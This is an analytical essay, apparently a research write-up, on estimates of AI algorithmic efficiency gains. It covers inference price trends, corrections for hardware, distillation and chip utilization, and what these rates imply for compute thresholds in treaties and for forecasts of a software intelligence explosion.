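The cost of reaching a fixed score fell, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3× to 18× a year, depending on the benchmark. This range is rough because only a handful of models held the top score on each benchmark.

The two trends are compatible because they concern different models. Suppose the price of a fixed amount of inference falls tenfold while the next record takes 100 times as much inference. Matching the old record then costs a tenth of what it did, and setting the new one costs ten times what the old one originally cost. Developers have adopted larger models and longer reasoning, which have raised costs by more than efficiency gains have lowered them.

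In ordinary use, costs can also rise because people give models larger tasks, which Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates from inference scaling. Larger tasks can't explain the cost increase on GPQA-Diamond, where the questions stayed the same.

Higher spending accounts for part of the apparent progress on benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues found that record scores on GPQA-Diamond improved 48% faster before they adjusted for the cost of each run than after. The difference was only 14% on AIME and 12% on SWE-bench Verified, so most of the progress on those two didn't depend on paying more.

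### Is a lower price the same as better efficiency?

The 3× estimate assumes that open-weight prices stay close to costs, or at least that the markup doesn't change much. A constant markup raises every price by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the trend. But if the markup shrinks, prices fall even without any efficiency gain, and the estimate will overstate how much efficiency improved.

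Comparing open-weight models with the full sample should reveal shrinking markups on closed models, but the results are inconsistent across benchmarks. On AIME, frontier prices fell 11.7× a year for all models and 4.7× for open-weight ones. If markups explained the whole gap, they would have shrunk 2.5× a year, or more than fourfold over the 19 months, so sellers would have had to start by charging at least four times their costs. On GPQA-Diamond, the same calculation implies that markups shrank by only about a fifth in total. A model's price per token is the same on both benchmarks, so markups are unlikely to explain both results. Developers of closed models may have improved faster at mathematics. The intervals also overlap so much that chance could account for either gap.

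Cottier and colleagues likewise thought that thinner margins might explain some of the price falls, but found no clear evidence of it. Subsidies are just as hard to rule out. A company that sells below cost to win customers appears more efficient than it is, and its apparent efficiency improves if the subsidy grows. Zhu warns that list prices may be far from costs in a market with subsidies and strategic pricing. List prices also leave out discounts for large customers. And developers of closed models rarely change a model's price after release, so any later savings don't show up in prices until the next model comes out.

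In an earlier forum post on the same question, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues gave two reasons for using the cheapest host's price. The developers of open-weight models often charge much more than independent hosts, perhaps because customers trust them more. Hosts also have to choose between speed and price, so taking the lowest price should avoid mistaking a decision to serve customers faster for a loss of efficiency. When a commenter questioned whether this price was close to the cost of serving one more request, Gundlach and colleagues agreed that many hosts still set prices with speed in mind, but hoped that the cheapest hosts at least made similar choices to one another.

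The scores and prices may also come from different versions of the same model, though nobody has checked. The scores come from Epoch AI's test runs, while the prices come from whichever host was cheapest. If some cheap hosts serve compressed, slightly worse versions, the data combine the full version's score with the compressed version's price.

Even with perfect competition, prices would reflect more than the number of operations. Hosts can cut costs by storing numbers with less precision, scheduling requests better or reusing earlier calculations. Gundlach and colleagues count all of these as algorithmic improvements, although some make each operation cheaper without reducing how many are needed. In the post, they also tracked the number of parameters a model uses per token, which is closer to a count of operations, but its trend differed widely between strong and weak models. The 3× is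 therefore best understood as the fall in running costs that isn't due to better chips, with some uncertainty about markups.

### Distillation and better teachers

Byrnes accepts the 3× figure and proposes that distillation is its main cause. As the largest models improve, developers can use their outputs to train better small models, which reach scores that once required a much larger model.

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that distillation should produce only a one-time gain. Small models improve suddenly when developers first adopt it, but after that each generation gains about as much as the large models it is distilled from. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Flash is presumably better than Gemini 2.5 Flash by about as much as Gemini 3 Pro is better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Distillation would contribute nothing further unless the technique improved.

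Byrnes answered with an example. Alice distils an older Claude model into a student with 100 billion parameters. Bob distils a newer, stronger Claude model into one with 40 billion. Bob's student loses more in distillation because it is smaller, but it has a better teacher, so the two students might get the same scores. Bob's student needs only 40% as many operations per token as Alice's.

This answers the objection, because the commenter was comparing student models with their teachers, while a price trend compares students from different years at a fixed score. The gap between student and teacher can stay constant while the model size needed for a given score keeps falling. The commenter largely accepted this but thought such gains would mostly come from better data.

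Byrnes's mechanism also means that the inference trend depends on training, because teachers improve partly when developers use more compute to train them. If training budgets stopped growing, teachers would improve more slowly, and one source of cheaper inference would weaken even if researchers kept finding new ideas. The price of an open-weight model doesn't reflect this dependence, because a host doesn't pay to train the model or its teacher.

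It is uncertain whether distillation explains *most* of the gain. Phi-4, the model behind the 900× figure, learned partly from text written by GPT-4o, whose score it matched. But on hard mathematics, Erol and colleagues found that reasoning models lowered the cost of a correct answer far more than cheap models did. Reasoning models saved 74% of what a correct answer would have cost without them on MATH-500 and 81% on AIME, while models priced below $1 per million tokens saved 3% and 0.2%. On school arithmetic problems, the cheap models saved 50%. This isn't a direct test of Byrnes's view, since some of the reasoning models may be distilled. Gundlach and colleagues also list mixture-of-experts designs, longer training of small models and better network designs among the ways to use fewer parameters, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

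If distillation explains much of the trend, benchmark prices probably exaggerate how much cheaper useful work has become. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also expects that models below some size can't be good at long, varied tasks, however well developers distil them.

### Why 3× for inference doesn't confirm 3× for training

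The 3× estimate for training is based on loss up to 2023, while the 3× estimate for inference is based on benchmark prices in 2024 and 2025. Even if both estimates covered the same years and used the same tests, we would have no reason to expect equal rates.

Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If developers increase N and D in proportion, N grows with the square root of compute. If better methods then cut the training compute needed for some score by a factor of 3, the model that reaches that score will have about 1.7 (√3) times fewer parameters and use about 1.7 times fewer operations per token. Training would have to become 9 times more efficient for operations per token to fall by a factor of 3 in this way.

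The two rates can move in opposite directions. When developers train a small model for longer to make it cheaper to run, an analyst tracking prices records progress, while one tracking training compute might record a decline. Replacing a larger training run with longer reasoning has the reverse effect.

Epoch AI treats falling development costs and falling token prices as separate trends. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the cost of developing a model falls 3× a year, and that token prices at a given performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

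## Removing hardware gains without counting them twice

Estimates in FLOP need no correction for cheaper chips, because a training run of 10²¹ operations has the same count on any chip. Estimates in dollars do, because the same operations cost less each year. The cost of an operation is

cost per operation = price of a chip-hour ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

where utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually reaches. If sellers' markups stay the same, the yearly fall in the cost of a given performance is therefore a product:

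fall in cost = fall in operations × rise in utilization × rise in peak operations per dollar

Dividing by the last factor removes the effect of better chips, but the result still includes gains in utilization, which a count of operations leaves out.

### A 30% fall in cost or a 30% gain in performance

Gundlach and colleagues made this adjustment to derive their estimate of 3× a year for inference from falling prices. They assumed that the cost of a given level of hardware performance falls 30% a year, so they divided the yearly price declines by 1/0.7, or 1.43. For open-weight models on the frontier, this reduces the yearly decline from 4.60× to 3.22× on GPQA-Diamond and from 4.68× to 3.28× on AIME.

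Their source for the 30% is Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much performance, the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by 23% rather than 30%. Dividing by 1.30 instead of 1.43 gives 3.54× and 3.60×.

The description of Rahman's method supports the smaller correction. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, divided the price of an eight-chip server by eight, adjusted for inflation and calculated the improvement in performance per dollar. When it announced its hardware database, Epoch AI also wrote that leading chips become "30% more cost-effective" each year. The misreading is common. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* also cites Epoch AI for a 30% yearly fall in the cost of fixed performance.

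Comparisons between individual chips don't consistently support either rate. By Stanford HAI's figures, performance per dollar rose 16.9× between Nvidia's P100 of April 2016 and its H100, announced in March 2022, which is about 1.6× a year. Starting from the V100 of 2017 instead gives 3.3×, or about 1.27× a year. The difference comes from a fivefold jump between the P100 and the V100, when Nvidia added tensor cores, which are circuits specialized for multiplying matrices, and that jump has little to do with the price of tokens in 2025.

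The choice between 1.30 and 1.43 changes the result by only 10%, which is small compared with the 90% interval for GPQA-Diamond of 1.5× to 6.8× after the published adjustment. The analyst's choice of hardware trend matters more.

### What a dollar of hardware buys

A newer estimate from Epoch AI covers 24 types of chip and weights them by how much buyers spent on each. In constant dollars, performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Token prices are in current dollars, so the matching figure is 45%, which reduces the two price trends to 3.17× and 3.23×. These are almost exactly the published results, so the misreading of Rahman happened to produce a figure close to a better estimate for the right years.

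Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) allows another rough check. Training compute for frontier models grows 5× a year and training costs grow 3.5×, so each year a dollar spent on training buys about 1.43× as many operations as it did the year before.

Hardware improved at a very uneven pace, however. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then about doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Most of Gundlach and colleagues' price data come from the fast phase, and dividing by 2 to remove the hardware gains would leave only 2.3× for algorithms. That probably overcorrects, because the hardware figures describe newly sold chips, while companies that host models also use chips they already own. An H100 bought at the end of 2025 gave only about 25% more performance per dollar than one bought in early 2023.

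The average can also rise because buyers change suppliers. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, while Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much. But Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, and an outside customer would pay more. Switching to TPUs lowers the price per token only to the extent that Google passes on the savings.

Many hosts rent their chips, and rents depend on chip supply as well as technology. According to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), the rent for an H100 rose 22% in a month, to $3.28 an hour in early September 2026, because newer chips were in short supply. If token prices had stayed flat that month, an adjustment based on rents would have shown a 22% gain in efficiency, and one based on purchase prices would have shown none. It is also unclear which rent to use. *H100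 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour at about the same time as the $2.74 transaction rate.

All these measures use peak arithmetic speed. But to generate a token, a chip also has to read the model's parameters from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit arithmetic speed in Nvidia's top data-center chips grew 68.7% a year from 2007 to 2025, while memory bandwidth grew only 29.6%. Launch prices rose 22.7% a year, so bandwidth per dollar grew just 5.6% a year, compared with about 37% for arithmetic.

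If bandwidth were the only limit, better hardware would explain very little of the fall in token prices. Hosts ease this limit by serving many users at once, so each read of the parameters produces many tokens. Peak speed may also understate hardware gains. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6×.

The table shows how much the hardware measure affects the estimate for inference.

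| Hardware measure | Yearly gain per dollar | Left on GPQA-Diamond | Left on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, top Nvidia chips, 2007 to 2025 | 1.06× | 4.4× | 4.4× |
| Rahman's estimate, read as performance per dollar | 1.30× | 3.5× | 3.6× |
| The same estimate, read as a fall in cost | 1.43× | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Average chip sold since 2023, current dollars | 1.45× | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| Average chip sold since mid-2024 | about 2× | 2.3× | 2.3× |

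Number formats complicate the adjustment further. Chips can store numbers with fewer bits, which makes arithmetic less precise but faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that halving the bits usually doubles the speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports a tenfold speedup from switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers on tensor cores, on top of ordinary growth that doubled speed every 2.3 years.

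Epoch AI's 49% figure is based on a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't count as an improvement. This makes chips comparable, but it leaves savings from lower precision in the part of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues call algorithmic. If hosts halved their costs within a year by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, that would account for 2× of a 3.2× gain and leave only 1.6× for a reduction in the number of operations.

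### Energy instead of dollars

Measuring energy use avoids the problem of markups. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) divided the accuracy of models running on local hardware, such as laptops, by the power they used. Better models and better chips together raised this ratio 5.3× from 2023 to 2025. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 3.1× gain from the same work with hardware held constant, and describe it as similar to their own estimate of 3× a year.

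But the 3.1× covers two years. The annual factor is √3.1, or 1.76×, which gives a halving time of about 15 months instead of 7½. Gundlach and colleagues seem to use a yearly figure elsewhere in the same paper, where they say a price fall of 1.7× a year among the weakest models is close to the energy estimates.

Even the converted rate measures accuracy per watt rather than the compute needed to reach a given accuracy. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80% at the same power, accuracy per watt only doubles, although the older methods might have needed a hundred times more compute to reach 80%. The ratio can therefore greatly understate a compute-equivalent gain. It can also overstate one, because power is energy per second. A model that takes twice as long to answer at the same wattage uses twice the energy but counts as no less efficient.

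Hardware gains are no easier to remove from an energy trend than from a price trend. Dividing 5.3 by 3.1 leaves 1.7× for better chips over the two years, or 1.3× a year. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives 1.4× a year for data-center hardware. Del Sozzo and colleagues found 1.55× a year for 16-bit arithmetic per watt in top Nvidia chips, but only 1.19× for memory bandwidth per watt.

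### Amodei's 4× a year

Hardware is also part of the uncertainty about Amodei's figure for training. The 2025 essay starts from a 2020 paper by Amodei's team, which put the shift due to algorithmic progress at 1.68× a year. Amodei thinks progress has probably sped up a lot since then, and guesses that "the number today is maybe ~4x/year". The 2020 paper is almost certainly Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2019, a rate equal to 1.68× a year. The essay gives no calculation for the increase from 1.68× to 4×.

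The essay also notes that the 1.68× "doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account", and it lists new hardware generations among the things that shift the curve, so the 4× could include cheaper chips. If it does, dividing by a hardware gain of 1.3× to 1.5× a year leaves about 2.7× to 3.1× a year.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes objects that Amodei's estimate of 4× a year would compound to 16,000× over seven years, which Byrnes considers absurd. A commenter replied that Amodei was estimating the current rate. Byrnes changed the wording slightly but still reads Amodei's essay as implying at least 3,000× over seven years. The essay describes occasional innovations worth about 10× each, and three of those would already multiply to 1,000×.

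The commenter's reading fits the word "today" better. Suppose the rate was 1.68× a year until 2020 and then rose smoothly to 4× a year by 2025. The total gain over those five years would be about 120×, or about 330× if we include the two years before 2020. Multiplying the gains from individual innovations is also unreliable, because the experiments with older transformer parts showed that such gains overlap.

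Byrnes doubts that progress sped up that much, because the easiest improvements should have come first. The commenter suggests that growing numbers of researchers could have outweighed this. Either way, 4× is a guess about 2025 and shouldn't be applied to a whole decade.

### Chip utilization and double counting

Byrnes also suspects that some of Amodei's 4× is really growth in compute. In one example, Anthropic uses its chips at 60% utilization and then buys more. Connections between the chips become a bottleneck, utilization falls to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. This makes the cluster 1.5 times as productive, and Amodei might count it as a 1.5× gain from algorithms.

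Suppose the company had doubled its number of chips. With utilization back at 60%, it does twice as much useful computation as before the purchase. An analyst who multiplies the doubling of compute by a 1.5× algorithmic gain gets 3×, although the true increase is 2×.

In Byrnes's other example, Anthropic buys chips that support a number format with fewer bits, its staff adapt the training process to that format, and costs fall by a factor of 1.3. To an outsider, this looks like buying chips with more peak operations per dollar, so calling it algorithmic progress as well would count the gain twice.

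Whether to count the gain from a new number format as a software improvement depends on how the analyst measures hardware. Operations per second in the new format already include the gain, so counting it as software too would count it twice. Epoch AI's measure, which multiplies operations by bits, leaves the gain out of the hardware trend, so counting it as a software improvement is correct.

Published utilization figures suggest that there has been little lasting gain. A commenter on Byrnes's post, in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists these for large training runs:

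| Training run or system | Year | Hardware | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | One V100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,000 TPU v4 chips | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 16,000 H100s | 38% to 43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 32,000 H100s | 39% |

Even the rise in utilization from 30% to 55% is only 1.13× a year over five years, and the 2025 figure is lower than 2022's. The commenter concludes that most of this optimization work offsets the growing overhead of communication between chips. Byrnes accepted the point and revised the post, which had allowed for a gain of up to 20× from such optimizations. Utilization also can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep growing exponentially.

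These figures weaken the case that better utilization is a large part of a genuine 4×, but they don't show that Amodei counted anything twice. Byrnes calls double counting probable but admits to being confused about what the 4× includes. Another commenter points out that engineers have to adapt their software to every new chip, which makes hardware and software gains hard to separate even with full information. A reduction in cost becomes a double count when someone multiplies it by growth in compute that already includes the same gain.

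The list is also limited to training. Many optimizations help only with inference, so rising utilization could explain more of the fall in token prices than of the fall in training costs.

Utilization can affect even estimates in FLOP. According to Stanford HAI, Epoch AI calculates training compute either from a model's design and data, by counting operations, or from the hardware and how developers used it. The second method needs a utilization figure. If an analyst assumes 40% and the developer achieved 60%, the compute estimate is a third too low, and the model looks 1.5 times as efficient as it was.

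### GPT-2 for $73

Byrnes compares the dollar costs of training GPT-2 and nanochat, using figures from nanochat's creator, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In 2019, training GPT-2 took 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000. Seven years later, nanochat matched GPT-2's score after three hours on eight H100s, for $73. The cost fell about 600×, which is 2.5× a year, or halving every nine months.

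That is close to Ho and colleagues' eight-month figure, but theirs is for operations and this one is for dollars. Byrnes's rough breakdown of the 600× attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, guesses a factor of 2.5 for optimizations such as better use of the chips, and attributes the rest to better data and learning methods. The factor of 6 comes from compounding Epoch AI's annual 30% over seven years, which treats the 30% as a gain in performance per dollar.

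| What the analyst removes | Gain left over seven years | Annual factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600× | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Hardware | 100× | 1.9× | 13 months |
| Hardware and optimizations | 40× | 1.7× | 16 months |

If the 30% is a fall in cost, the hardware gain would be 12× instead of 6×. Removing that leaves a gain of about 50×, or a halving time of 15 months.

Counting chip-hours avoids the need for prices. GPT-2 used 5,376 chip-hours on TPU v3s and nanochat used 24 on H100s, or 224 times fewer. By Stanford HAI's figures, an H100 has about 8 times the peak speed of a V100. If a TPU v3 was about as fast as a V100, nanochat used 28 times less peak compute than GPT-2. The peak compute needed therefore fell by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving every 17 months. This rate still includes any change in utilization.

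The gap between this 28× and the 100× in the table suggests that Byrnes's 6× for hardware is too low. At the prices Karpathy gives, a chip-hour also became 2.6 times cheaper, so a dollar bought about 21 times as much peak compute. Part of that price drop may reflect a different rental market instead of better chips. A commenter on Byrnes's post thinks TPUs usually run closer to their peak speed than recent GPUs do. If that was true of GPT-2's TPUs and nanochat's GPUs, the number of operations fell by more than 28×.

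## Applying an estimate to a forecast or a compute limit

A rate of algorithmic progress is useful for a forecast only if it measures the quantity the forecast depends on. The table matches four common questions with published estimates.

| Question | Estimates that bear on it | Estimates that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| When will another developer reproduce today's best capability with less compute? | Catch-up rates: Anson Ho's 10× a year, Scher's 16× to 60× | The eight-month study, which leaves out post-training; Patel and Han's 1.57×, which also leaves out distillation |
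| How far will the frontier move? | 6× from Ho and colleagues; 3.5× from Whitfill and colleagues | Catch-up rates |
| What will a fixed task cost to run? | Trends in the price of completed tasks, roughly 5× to 10× a year | Training rates; prices per token |
| What happens if training compute stops growing? | Rates at constant compute, such as Patel and Han's 1.57× | Rates from frontier models whose compute was growing |

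Scher's lines follow the most efficient developer in the world at each date, so they indicate when the first developer will reproduce a capability with less compute. Most developers will take longer. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap between a single developer's better and worse models, which would take about 19 months to close at 10× a year.

Forecasts that use catch-up rates overstate how fast the frontier advances. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds about 0.168 units. If training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 6×, the frontier should rise 0.57 units a year. With a catch-up rate of 60× in place of the 6×, it should rise 0.96 units a year, but even after April 2024 it rose only 0.69.

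A buyer estimating running costs should use the price trend itself. To estimate how much more work its existing chips will do, a company should use Gundlach and colleagues' 3× estimate, which excludes gains from cheaper hardware.

### One capability, four projections

Suppose reaching some capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, it will be 10²⁶/aᵗ FLOP after t years. Training such a model in 100 days now takes about 29,000 H100 chips, assuming a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% utilization.

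| Annual factor | FLOP needed in two years | H100s for a 100-day run | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 4 × 10²⁵ | 12,000 | 10 years |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 10²⁴ | 290 | 2 years |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10²² | 8 | 1.1 years |

After two years at the slowest rate, the capability still requires a large data center, while at the fastest rate it requires only a single eight-chip server. The last row is the least credible because a 60× rate is unlikely to last two years.

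### Thresholds in laws and treaties

A regulator who wants a FLOP limit to keep covering the same capability has to lower it as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the regulator lowers it 3× a year. After two years, the limit will be 11 times too high if the true rate is 10×, and 400 times too high if the true rate is 60×. In both cases, dangerous models will fall below it. If the true rate is 1.57×, the limit will be 3.7 times too low and will cover models the regulator never meant to control.

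*The Closing Window*, which cites the range of 3× to 60×, considers a treaty that would ban training runs above a threshold and move all large clusters into monitored data centers. Algorithmic progress would undermine both parts, because states would have to keep lowering the threshold and dangerous training could move to clusters too small to monitor. If a single consumer chip were ever enough for such training, limits on compute would probably stop working.

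The paper concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. This conclusion depends on the fast end of the range of estimates. In six months, the compute needed falls 7.7-fold at a rate of 60× a year but only 1.7-fold at 3× a year, and a modest safety margin in the compute threshold could cover the smaller drop.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal that Forethought discusses, sets a compute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would come within the limit in about four years. At Anson Ho's estimate of 10× a year, it would take two years.

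But the treaty's main purpose is to prevent capabilities that no model has yet, and catch-up rates don't describe those. Developers catch up partly by learning from the leader's model, and under the treaty nobody could train a new leader with more compute. Ho and colleagues found that models with about the same training compute improved by the equivalent of roughly 11× a year, but their developers could learn from larger models. A government that worries about copies of existing models should therefore plan for 10× or more a year. For capabilities beyond the frontier, the rate under a cap is probably lower, though nobody has measured it.

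Faster progress also makes a treaty harder to verify. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could exempt data centers with too few chips for a large training run. They warn that developers might link several sites of, for example, 5,000 chips each. In the projection above, a single site of that size would be enough within two years at 3× a year. They list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification, but think countries could verify many agreements if they gave inspectors enough access.

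### When compute growth changes

Multiplying the growth of training compute by a measured rate of algorithmic progress works only while compute keeps growing as it did when analysts measured the rate. If compute growth slows, algorithmic progress should slow too. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that some inventions save more compute in larger training runs.

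Whitfill and colleagues assume that the compute available for experiments limits the discovery of better algorithms, and that this experiment compute grows in step with training compute. In their model, algorithmic efficiency therefore grows in proportion to compute over the long run. They estimate that training compute grew about 3.9× a year and efficiency 3.5×, so effective compute grew almost 14× a year.

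If compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, to about 2× a year, efficiency growth in their model also halves, to 1.9×, and effective compute grows 3.7× a year. A forecaster who kept efficiency growth at the old 3.5× would predict 7× a year, and after three years the forecast of effective compute would be nearly seven times too high. The length of tasks that AI can complete would also grow half as fast. In one of their projections with slower compute growth, models reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

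This model assumes the strongest possible link between compute and algorithms, because it gives research labor no role. A slowdown would probably have a smaller effect than this model predicts, but a forecast that holds the efficiency rate fixed assumes it would have no effect.

A related error is to apply a rate from large training runs to small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* interprets the experiments with old and new network designs as showing gains of 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier. Over five years, these compound to about 8× and 98×. Someone who used the frontier rate to predict what a university group could do on a small, fixed budget would overestimate its progress about 13-fold.

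The error can also be in the opposite direction, because some improvements help small models most. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, reports that filtering the training text helps when compute is scarce, but that not filtering is best with enough compute.

### Would a compute cap slow research?

If researchers need compute to find better algorithms, a compute cap might slow algorithmic progress as well as training. Barnett (2025) tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, using 36 pre-training innovations behind the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

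| Innovation | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

Barnett considered caps on both operations and hardware, and ZeRO shows why. A quarter of the innovations took almost no operations to develop, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a whole model. But some of these, including ZeRO, require many chips at once, so a limit on hardware would block them even if a limit on operations didn't.

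Much of this research would have been possible under strict compute caps. About half of the innovations used fewer operations than training GPT-2 did, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips probably won't slow it much in rival states.

Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, the number of operations needed grew 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.4×). If that continues, the median innovation will need 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might slow research. The treaty's limit is looser because it applies to each training run, while Barnett's caps apply to all the compute a researcher uses in a given period.

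The count leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training and anything closed companies kept secret, so the true compute used was higher. Researchers under a compute cap would probably waste less, though. The more serious limitation is that Barnett gives every innovation equal weight, although a few account for most of the measured gains.

The transformer is the most important example. Its inventors used about 1% of the computing speed of eight H100s, so no plausible cap would have prevented its discovery. But a cap would have made both the transformer and the Chinchilla correction much less valuable, because they matter most in large training runs. Counting the discoveries a cap would have prevented therefore understates the effect of limiting the size of training runs.

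Forethought concludes that if most gains depend on scale, a hard cap on training runs will hold for longer than the 3× figure implies, and there is less need to ban research. The opposite policy, slowing algorithmic progress while letting training runs grow, looks weaker. *AI 2040*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, takes this approach and would let runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Forethought doubts that anyone could avoid finding better algorithms while training runs grew that much, because good ideas become obvious in large runs. For example, even a badly built transformer would now easily beat older networks.

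### AI research without more compute

The same rates matter in a dispute over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the stock of chips stays fixed. The standard model is

g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, g its growth rate, and R the amount of research effort. δ is a constant, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

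If g has been roughly constant while research effort grew, the two effects must have cancelled out, so λ × (growth of R) = β × g. The returns to research, r, are therefore

r = λ/β = g/(growth of R)

Suppose AI then does all the research. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A and g is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. A higher measured rate of algorithmic progress directly raises r.

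*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses 3× a year for efficiency and assumes that research effort also triples each year, so r is exactly 1. It doesn't assume full automation, and asks instead how much a better model would have to raise research productivity for progress to sustain its own acceleration. The answer is about 15% for each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index, roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Other rates change both numbers:

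| Efficiency gain a year | Returns to research, r | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (small scale) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5× (frontier pre-training) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

The paper puts the actual gain since early 2025 at no more than about 9% per point and concludes that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration. That conclusion depends on the 3× a year figure and would reverse at anything above about 7×. The 9% is probably too high, because the paper uses the fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff without discounting it. Research effort may also now be growing faster than 3× a year, which would lower r.

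Tadepalli uses an averaged efficiency rate of about 2.5× a year and gets returns of 1.07. In this model, an explosion also requires AI to keep taking over more research tasks. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this share is not a probability. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

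Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if AI R&D were fully automated and r stayed in that range, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, provided nothing else held it back. They consider the evidence on compute mixed. The limited data suggest that an intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. They want governments to prepare ways to pace automated research and to require AI companies to report the data that would settle this question.

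Scale dependence lowers the estimates of r because it means that growth in training compute produced some of the gains that the model attributes to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute, so capability would eventually stop rising if compute were fixed. The paper also gives a reason to doubt this. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected compute to grow, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for and find a different kind.

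In the essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho weighs both effects. Replacing 3× with 10× should roughly double the estimated returns, not raise them "several-fold" as Ho thinks, because r depends on the number of doublings a year, and 10× is 2.1 times as many doublings as 3×. Ho gives more weight to the compute bottleneck and now considers an explosion less likely, though still possible. Ho argues that if inventions that greatly improve models without more compute were easy to find, researchers would probably have found them already. Better training data might avoid the bottleneck, for example if AI systems could build better tasks for reinforcement learning. Ho puts the chance of an improvement of five orders of magnitude in one year at about 15%.

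Forethought thinks that scale dependence could make an explosion either more or less likely. It lowers the estimate of past progress at constant compute, which makes an explosion less likely if the future resembles the past. But it also makes that resemblance less certain, because each increase in compute may make new kinds of algorithms worth finding. There might be many more improvements to discover in an explosion that began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP than in one that began at 10²⁷.
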